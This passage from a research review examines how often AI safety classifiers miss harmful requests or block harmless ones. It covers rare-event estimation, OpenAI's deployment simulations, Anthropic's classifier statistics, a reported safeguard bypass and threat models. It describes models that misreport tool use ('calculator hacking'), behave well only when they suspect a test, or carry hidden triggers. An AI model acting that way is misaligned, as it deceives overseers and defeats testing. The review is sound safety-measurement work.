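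The method can predict failures that have not yet happened, which a count of past failures cannot do. It relies on the pattern continuing and does not cover distribution shift.

A safety classifier usually gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, so the elicitation probability would be either 0 or 1, with no pattern to extend. A tester could use the harm scores instead. If the lowest scores among 1,000 harmful items were 0.62, 0.66 and 0.69, the tester could estimate how many harmful items it would take before one scored below a threshold of 0.5. This requires harm scores to follow a regular enough pattern, and whether they do is an open question.

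### What an estimate of false negatives would require

Subset simulation suits a safety classifier in some respects. The harm score provides a graded measure of severity, so the program could move step by step towards lower scores. It would also require fewer labels. The example with a failure rate of 0.00037 took 3,700 queries, while direct sampling would need about 270,000 harmful items to estimate that rate with an error of 10%. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" would be unsuitable, as with CMA-ES, because it provides no graded score.

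The main difficulty is determining whether each item is actually harmful. A false negative must be harmful as well as low-scoring, and most low-scoring items are harmless. As with the badly drawn digits, most of the apparent misses could be the generator's mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the items it produces as harmful are actually harmless, and that the classifier passes nearly all of these but only 0.1% of the harmful ones. Even if a checker removed 95% of the harmless items, the measured false-negative rate would still be about 50% too high.

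The program would therefore have to check the label at every step and reject any move to a harmless item. People could label a few thousand items, but they would have to work in many short rounds because each step depends on the one before. A language model would be faster, but its mistakes matter more as the failures become rarer. Both would have trouble with borderline items. Labellers at Redwood disagreed on a tenth of the adversarial examples, so an estimate for such examples could not be much more exact than the definition of an injury.

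Wang and colleagues come closest to this application. They estimate how often Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful response when some users attack it with jailbreak prompts, and they use the guard model Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Their program doesn't aim for the harmful responses directly. It estimates the probability of a region A of the guard model's internal activations in which harmful responses are common, then converts the result:

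P(harmful) = P(A) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of responses in the region that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that fall in the region. If the region contained 0.01% of responses and had 80% precision and 60% recall, the estimated share of all responses that are harmful would be 0.013%.

Wang and colleagues' estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Precision and recall depend on the kind of attack. When they applied the precision and recall from one style of jailbreak to another, the error rose to about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after they remeasured them.

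This experiment can't detect the guard model's false negatives because it uses the guard's verdicts as ground truth, so a harmful response that Llama Guard passes counts as harmless. To measure these misses, a tester would need labels from another source, including enough known misses to estimate the recall. Redwood's final classifier missed two injuries in the whole test. If one fell inside the region and the other outside, the measured recall would be 50%, but with only two cases the true recall could be almost any value.

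The reference distribution is the remaining problem. Wang and colleagues assume that a fraction η of users are attackers and multiply the failure rate under attack by η. They treat η as a free parameter and use values from one in ten to one in 1,000 in their main results. Across that range, the estimated failure rate changes by a factor of 100, however accurately the tester measures everything else.

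## Evidence from deployed systems

Wang and colleagues had to treat the share of attackers among users as unknown. A company that runs a chatbot, however, can test a new model before release on messages its users have already sent. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They measured how often language models misbehave, not how often safety classifiers err. But they also made forecasts from a collection of real prompts that had caused failures before, which comes close to testing whether realistic failures predict what happens in deployment.

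### Replaying real conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, starts with a conversation between a user and the current model. A program picks one of the user's messages, deletes everything after it and has the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as misreporting the result of a tool. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after the new model's release. After the release, the same grader measures the actual rate in real conversations.

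The team used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made simulation compare less favorably.

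Across the 20 categories and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and any forecast that reflects these differences will correlate well, so the typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

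### Prompts that had caused failures before

OpenAI also tests each new model on Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are realistic because they came from real users. If a collection of realistic failures were enough to predict how failure rates will change, OpenAI should be able to predict the change from this set.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods in nine content categories over three releases, 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve. Across all 27 cases, simulation was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

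Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the set could not detect changes of 2.5 to 18 times in the rate of unsafe answers in use. Those rates were very low, at most 4.6 per 100,000 replies, and the size of the changes is uncertain. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven, a difference too small to settle much. In the other three misses, the hard prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, unsafe answers to the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

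The set was also a poor guide to which failures were common in actual use. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the hard prompts on hate, over six times the share for violent wrongdoing. In actual use, however, hateful replies were the less common of the two, at 11.4 per 100,000. The failure rate on the hard prompts was about 1,000 times the real rate for hate and about 50 times for violent wrongdoing, so no single scaling factor would convert hard-prompt failure rates into real ones.

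Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate correction for each category. Using results from the three earlier models, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the hard prompts to the logarithm of the rate in use, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. The table compares this forecast with simulation and with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2. Figures are per 100,000 replies.

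| Category | Previous rate | Simulation | Hard prompts | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
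| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Simulation forecast the actual rate more closely than the hard prompts did in six of the nine categories. A statistical test also favoured simulation (p = 0.047), but the team had already seen the outcomes when they corrected the hard-prompt forecasts and ran the final version of the test, so they do not count it as confirmation. The hard-prompt forecasts were worst where the prompts no longer produced failures. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

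This is close to a direct test of whether collected failures on realistic inputs predict failure rates in use, because the prompts came from the same product as the traffic and the team checked its forecasts against the models' behavior after release. But the failures belonged to language models, whose replies vary and depend on tools, and a safety classifier might behave more regularly. The prompts also came from users rather than a latent-space search, and OpenAI kept those on which earlier models had failed. A latent search finds failures of the current classifier, which may be better evidence about that classifier than its predecessors' failures would be. It also selects far more aggressively, which could make the errors it finds even less representative.

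Collected failures can be mislabeled, just as generated ones can. When GPT-5.5 scored poorly on the hate prompts, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

Later releases show that the two kinds of test can direct a developer to different problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic", and reports results from both tests for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard prompts, unsafe answers involving gore rose from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while those involving sexual content fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%. But the simulation predicted 40% more sexual content violations in use, and OpenAI does not list gore among the significant changes. OpenAI published the card before checking these predictions against real use. It also could not fairly check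 its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation. In September 2026, OpenAI was still citing results on challenging requests drawn from production as evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer.

### Where the replay falls short

Simulation did not clearly beat a forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues note that simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which categories those will be, and choosing categories because their rates changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage.

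The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test that uses real prompts can therefore still be unrealistic if the tools around the model behave differently than in deployment.

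Tools can be simulated more faithfully with some effort. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a second language model simulated the tools and a third tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. The third model initially mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, after the researchers gave the simulator more information, including the original code, the earlier conversation and records of past tool responses.

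A similar check shows how much ordinary test prompts differ from real traffic. GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of standard evaluations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Testers could use the same check to find artificial wording in generated prompts, but it would not measure how often users ask such things.

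The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached. Someone planning to misuse a model has reasons to prefer a temporary chat or refuse data sharing, so the sample may contain too few deliberate attempts. The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, adding further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a person whose request has just been blocked may well rephrase it, and a classifier has to withstand those later attempts too.

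OpenAI puts the lowest detectable failure rate at about one in 200,000 messages. Studying rarer failures would require the rare-event estimators described in the previous section or a deliberate search. The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. An audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds, and the team concludes that none occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times. The audit's only recorded success is retrospective, a finding that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

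Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In about half or more of the categories, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Forecasts were less accurate when the team replayed older conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 for 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Using WildChat, the team could still correctly predict which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, so outside researchers can learn something without private records.

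### Classifier errors on ordinary requests

Developers publish much less about the errors their safety classifiers make in deployment. Most available figures come from Anthropic and concern false positives. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that screens requests and replies for help with dangerous weapons. An early prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), even this increase limited the system's practical use.

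The next version refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, during a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first screens every exchange with a probe of the model's activations, which takes little compute and flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University. A slower classifier then helps to decide which of these to block. Fewer than one in 100 flagged exchanges therefore ends in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes it as a refusal rate on production traffic. If the second description is right, some of the refusals were correct and the false-positive rate is below 0.05%.

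Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has much broader classifiers. When one of them flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with 0.05% per query, because a session can contain many queries. At that per-query rate, about 1% of sessions with 20 queries would include a refusal. The 5% also includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag.

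Many of the remaining errors were deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would affect people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. In August it retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. A developer can find this kind of false positive without a search, because the inputs are ordinary and the threshold and rules guarantee that the classifier will flag them.

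What counts as a classifier error also depends on policy, which can change. In cybersecurity, Anthropic counts a blocked request for debugging or log analysis as a likely false positive, but it intentionally blocks a large share of slightly more ambiguous requests, such as looking for software weaknesses that other tools can already find. With Fable 5.1, in September, it began to allow searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer interventions per coding session, partly for this reason. Some of the reduction therefore came from changing what the classifier should block, and the rest from fewer mistakes.

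OpenAI, by contrast, estimates that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Without labels showing which blocked requests were harmful, it is unclear whether the increase reflects better detection, a lower threshold or both.

### Deliberate attempts and missed requests

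False negatives are harder to count because someone has to look for them among the requests the classifier passed. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of these. A reviewer would have to read about 200,000 exchanges, on average, to find one miss. Instead, developers mostly publish results from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past a system.

For the two-stage system, Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but the ratio is not a false-negative rate, because one person may make hundreds of related attempts and a single missed item may not count as a high-risk vulnerability. The testers' attempts are also a separate reference distribution, and there is no evidence of how closely it resembles real attackers' requests. OpenAI supplements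 its human testers with automated search, and used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards.

The best-documented incident began within days of Fable 5's release, when researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

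Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the failure was minor. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. The paper places the behaviour in the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it also reports that US government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards very strong. Whether or not the failure was minor, it shows that a deliberate attempt could succeed against a deployed classifier. It does not show how many users had done the same, because researchers found it by looking for it.

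Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, much as Qi and colleagues' guard models did when trained on too few harmless prompts. Fixing one deliberately induced failure added errors on ordinary requests, which are probably far more common than attacks. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not show whether other misses became rarer.

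None of these reports attributes a failure to gibberish. The weaknesses Anthropic found in its earlier classifiers involved hidden meaning, which an attack using random-looking tokens does not need. Leong's suffix search relied on access to the classifier's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their classifiers' weights private, so such attacks may seldom work on their systems. The attacks may also succeed without anyone reporting them publicly, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that such failures do not happen.

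### How selective reporting distorts the record

Harmless users who are refused have a reason to complain, while attackers who get an answer have a reason to keep quiet, so complaints will make false positives look more common, relative to misses, than they are. Reports of misses have a different bias because most come from researchers and bounty hunters, whom Anthropic now invites to submit ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They look for serious, repeatable failures and are unlikely to report a clumsy harmful request that the classifier overlooked. Published misses will therefore mostly be skilled, deliberate attempts, even if careless requests cause more of the misses in practice.

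Users can report only the errors they notice. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether a classifier had intervened or the model had just done badly. After protests, Anthropic made these interventions visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger, the company said hidden safeguards could be narrower and had allowed it to launch quickly "with very few false positives". Outsiders could not check that claim while the safeguards were hidden.

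Developers also choose which numbers to release. An 85% fall in unnecessary interventions is welcome, but it does not show how many remain. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change, and states only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research questions. A looser threshold alone could produce the same fall while missing more harmful requests. Security is a legitimate reason to withhold the details of a bypass, but not an overall miss rate.

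Independent tests can correct some of this, as Young's did for guard models that anyone can download. A commercial classifier is harder to measure because the developer can retune it at any time, as The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier changed within a month of launch and its biology classifier within two months, so an outside measurement from launch week would have been out of date by August.

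## Arguments over whether these failures matter in practice

Developers publish too little to show how often plausible inputs get past their safety classifiers, so researchers argue partly from general principles about whether these failures matter. AI safety researchers tend to worry about a single disastrous failure, while computer security researchers tend to ask what attackers have done so far.

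### The case for taking them seriously

A classifier that handles enough inputs will eventually meet even very rare failures. Ziegler and colleagues built their injury classifier with this in mind. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives a formula for the risk in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose that a system has passed n independent tests and will now handle m more inputs of the same kind. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, the chance of at least one failure in use is

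m / (m + n + 1).

A system that passes 200,000 tests without a failure has an 83% chance of failing at least once over the next million inputs. Lowering this to 1% would take about 99 million tests without a failure. These figures start from a pessimistic assumption about the failure rate, because developers usually have some reason to expect a low one.

However, this formula applies to every kind of failure, including ordinary ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits normal, unmodified examples until the classifier gets one wrong. This works on any imperfect classifier. Volume is therefore a reason to worry about errors in general, and an operator needs another reason to worry about those found by a latent search. Reviewers could look for similar inputs in the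 system's logs. If they found none in a random sample of a million, that kind of failure would make up less than about three in a million inputs, and volume would be a poor reason to prioritize it.

Failures can also occur without anyone intending them. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that when developers train one system against another that scores it, the first is likely to exploit the second's errors. For example, if a developer rewarded a language model whenever a safety classifier passed its reply, training would favour harmful replies that the classifier misses.

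This argument applies only if somebody trains a model against the classifier. Otherwise, unintended failures are the classifier's ordinary errors. A developer can also check the model's replies with human reviewers and a second classifier that isn't used in training. If these checks show no rise in harmful replies during training, the model is probably not exploiting the first classifier.

A third argument is that a filter for gibberish will not catch plausible failures. In Al-Lawati and colleagues' experiment, a perplexity filter that flagged every random-looking prompt let through about a third of the more fluent ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that automated searches against language models typically produce gibberish, whereas the strongest attacks often come from human experts, who use role-play, long conversations and social engineering. All of these can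 read like ordinary text.

But operators rarely rely on one filter. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that an attacker has to get past. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. If a second, independently trained classifier caught nearly all the readable failures of the first, it would matter little that a perplexity filter missed them. Leong ran this kind of test on suffixes, but had only one successful fluent prompt to try.

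### The case against

The most common objection is that a generator's outputs don't match the deployment distribution. Eshra and colleagues warned about this when they published their estimates, and Apruzzese and colleagues have evidence from a working system, a cybersecurity company's detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A generator trained on the same data would probably not have produced such pages, so a search through its latent space would have missed most of the difficult cases.

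A detector's uncertainty is not necessarily an error, and phishing pages differ from requests to a chatbot. The operator can also retrain the generator on recent traffic. Even an unrepresentative search can expose a real fault, as when Speth and colleagues traced some of a classifier's errors to bright backgrounds. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticise much of this research, agree that errors found by optimisation are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

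The objection would be much weaker if reviewers later found the most misses in the same categories where a search had succeeded most often. The closest existing test, OpenAI's comparison of collected hard prompts with replayed conversations, gave the objection some support, but it tested language models rather than safety classifiers.

A related objection is that finding a failure does not show that such failures are common. Because of the isoperimetric inequality, even a very accurate classifier has errors near most points in a high-dimensional latent space, so finding one is unsurprising. Gilmer and colleagues add that many defences against small changes to images increase the number of ordinary errors. Such a defence makes the system more vulnerable to anyone who repeatedly submits normal examples.

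One reply draws on *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019), which presents evidence that an image classifier's adversarial errors and its errors on randomly corrupted images are the same phenomenon. If something similar held in a generator's latent space, the distance to the nearest error would be a rough guide to the failure rate. Stutz and colleagues found a similar relationship on drawn letters: classifiers that resisted latent attacks also made fewer test errors. The objection would be much weaker if this relationship also held for safety classifiers and the harmful requests they miss in use.

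Ian Goodfellow makes the other reply in a dissenting passage of the paper he wrote with Gilmer. For each image, the fast gradient sign method produces one specific altered version. These versions fill no volume in the space of images, so random sampling would never find one, but an attacker can produce them at will. Goodfellow therefore thinks security depends more on whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models than on how often it occurs among ordinary inputs. He considers that frequency a good measure of risk only when no attacker is present.

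The last objection is that attackers do not have to write naturally, or use machine learning at all. Researchers have designed stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly examines whether supposed real-world attacks would have required the attacker to pass up an easier method.

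Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search.

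The database contains only what people noticed and reported, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. More importantly, the easiest attack on a chatbot's classifier may well be an ordinary sentence. Attackers can produce plausible failures by rewording their requests, without knowing what a latent space is. A large sample of successful attacks would help settle the matter. This objection would carry little weight for chatbots if most of the attacks were readable, but plausibility would be a poor guide to what attackers send if most consisted of codes and symbols.

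### What the attacker may submit

These arguments assume different threat models, which specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it only slightly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how this standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. Gilmer and colleagues propose sorting attackers by what they are free to submit.

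| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given item with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Sending spam, or posting objectionable images |
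| Anything at all | Fooling the face recognition on a stolen phone |

On-manifold search best matches attacks that have to look real to people, such as a disguise meant to fool guards. Most people who attack a chatbot's classifier are more like spammers. They need harmful content to get through, but usually no other person sees the request, so it can look as strange as they like. A search limited to plausible inputs therefore covers only some of their options. It is better suited to finding mistakes on requests from people who aren't attacking the system, or from attackers who happen to write plainly.

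A defence built for one threat model can fail completely under another. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence of a digit classifier against small pixel changes by altering only unimportant background pixels in the images. The digits remained readable, but the classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused a misclassification, typically within six attempts, and required no access to the model.

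A blog reply with the same title, *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, challenges their proposal by asking how anyone could define a change that "preserves the content". A precise definition would have to capture how people recognise the content, which may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. The same difficulty arises when checking whether a latent search has kept an item harmful.

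Rando and colleagues have a different concern, which is how to measure progress. They regard resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for security, though it at least allowed researchers to compare methods. Research on language models has since dropped the limit on the size of changes, so attackers may submit any text and, in some studies, even retrain the model. This is more realistic, but they argue that it has made progress very hard to measure. They accept both exposing real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding as reasons for adversarial research, and they ask researchers to state which one they have in mind. A search within a fixed latent radius is a well-defined problem, so it is easier to justify on scientific grounds than on practical ones.

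### Attackers as part of the deployment distribution

Once attackers use a system, their inputs belong to its deployment distribution, however odd they look. If η is the share of inputs that come from attackers, then

P_deployment(x) = (1 − η) · P_ordinary(x) + η · P_attack(x).

Goodfellow considers it too optimistic in most cases to design for η = 0, where attackers are never present, and too pessimistic to design for η = 1, where they always are. A defence that loses c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points under attack reduces total errors only if η is greater than c/(c + g). In Goodfellow's illustrative comparison of image classifiers, one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A defence that lost one point on ordinary inputs and gained 13 under attack would have the same threshold. For a safety classifier, missed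 harmful requests and blocked harmless ones would also need different weights, since missing a weapons request is much worse than blocking a recipe.

Attackers' inputs are harder to sample than ordinary users' inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker's method doesn't depend on the classifier, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the operator can collect some of them and retrain. If attackers adapt to each new classifier, P_attack changes every time the operator retrains. The operator then cannot assume that a failure rate measured before retraining applies to the new classifier, because the inputs may be different.

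### Benign and malign failures

How much a rare failure matters also depends on its cause. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or do what an outside attacker wants. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

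Christiano thinks benign failures are important, but that eliminating all of them is neither necessary nor possible. He considers malign failures less likely but more dangerous, because they systematically work against what people want. He hopes developers can rule them out even in the worst case. He acknowledges that the boundary is not always sharp. If a system searches very hard for whatever best satisfies a slightly wrong estimate of someone's preferences, an ordinary estimation error can also work systematically against that person.

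A classifier that lets a disguised request through fails benignly in this sense, even if great harm follows, because it has no goal of its own. Malign failures are mainly a concern for the more capable models whose output a safety classifier may have to screen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an engineering assistant that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and causes harm when it sees a real opportunity.

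Such a model could defeat any search for concrete inputs. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody knew when he proposed the example. A model could behave perfectly until its input contained those primes, which it could check by multiplying them. A tester could not produce that input, because doing so would require factoring the number. Yet the input might be plausible, such as a news story about a mathematician who had just factored RSA-2048. A search through a generator's latent space would therefore fail, as would a suffix search or a team of human testers.

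Simpler cues could also work. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can easily type "2032", but may not be able to fake all the other evidence a capable model would use to work out the date. Hilton also points out that such failures can become much more likely when the distribution of inputs changes. In this example, the cue would be absent from all real traffic before 2032 and present in nearly all of it once the year began.

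These examples show what a search could miss, but they don't show that any deployed model behaves this way. Christiano himself argues that training can make part of a model intelligent only if the model uses that part during training, so a competent malign failure would have to rely on parts that are active in ordinary use. Researchers who can interpret a model's internals might therefore find the problem without producing the cue. They could test this by planting behaviour triggered by hard-to-produce cues in experimental models and asking another team to look for it. If that team reliably found the hidden behaviour, the argument that a rare cue makes it undetectable would be much weaker.

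### Searching for descriptions

Hubinger's post develops Christiano's version of relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe an input that makes the model fail. The description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write. Casper and colleagues instead altered the model's activations. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), people may regard such attacks as unrealistic because they require access to the model's weights, which leaves them mainly useful as a development tool. A description has the advantage that one can ask how often real inputs will fit it.

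For a description α, Hubinger multiplies two probabilities and looks for the description with the largest product:

P(failure) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(failure | α).

P(α) is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description α, and P(failure | α) is the probability that the model fails on such an input. During training, the developer penalises the model according to the product of the two. Hubinger is concerned with unacceptable behaviour such as deception, not honest mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier's false negatives.

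Suppose that the description is "a harmful request presented as a draft that needs its grammar corrected". If one input in 10,000 fits this description and the classifier misses 30% of those that do, then

0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003.

The classifier therefore misses three such requests in every 100,000 inputs, or about 30 a day if it handles a million inputs daily. If both factors are right, their product is a minimum for the overall failure rate, because it excludes failures that don't fit the description.

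If the description α specifies one exact prompt, a tester can find P(failure | α) by running the classifier once, but P(α) is practically zero. If α is "any input", P(α) is 1, and P(failure | α) is the unknown failure rate that the tester wanted to find. A latent search returns exact prompts, so to learn about frequency, a tester has to work out what the failing prompts have in common and describe a wider group, as Speth and colleagues did when they grouped misread signs by their latent vectors.

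### Estimating the two factors

The formula's accuracy depends on two estimates, and an operator with access to logs can sometimes obtain both. In a million logged inputs, about 100 would fit the description in the example. If another model picks these out, reviewers have to label only those 100. Finding 30 misses among them would put P(failure | α) between about 21% and 39%, with 95% confidence. But the model that picks out the matches may also miss requests disguised well enough to fool the classifier, in which case both estimates could be too low.

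Before release, a new system has no logs, so the operator has to use older traffic or generated examples. A classifier might miss 30% of the grammar requests that a generator writes but only 5% of those that people write, which would make the estimated failure rate six times too high. Attackers can also change P(α). If somebody posts the grammar trick on a popular forum, its share of the traffic could rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 within days, and the failure rate would rise tenfold even though the classifier had not changed.

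If no one can turn a description into an example, there is nothing to sample. For these cases, Hubinger suggests asking a strengthened version of the model, perhaps assisted by people, for both probabilities. This version would have to give accurate probabilities and not share the original model's faults. He concludes that the approach depends above all on transparency, meaning tools that show what a model is computing.

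The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal structure. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. The probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, and one in 100 if they always occur together. When the Center described these methods in 2024, they had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which, unlike them, looks for concrete inputs.

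The Center argues that a rough estimate might still be enough to expose a deceptive model. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe should be far higher than a harmless model's. An operator needs a more accurate estimate to know how many harmful requests a classifier will miss. To test such estimates, the operator could write down both factors for several descriptions before a release, then have reviewers count the matching inputs and misses afterwards. If the products were often wrong by ten times or more, they would help little in deciding which failures to fix first.
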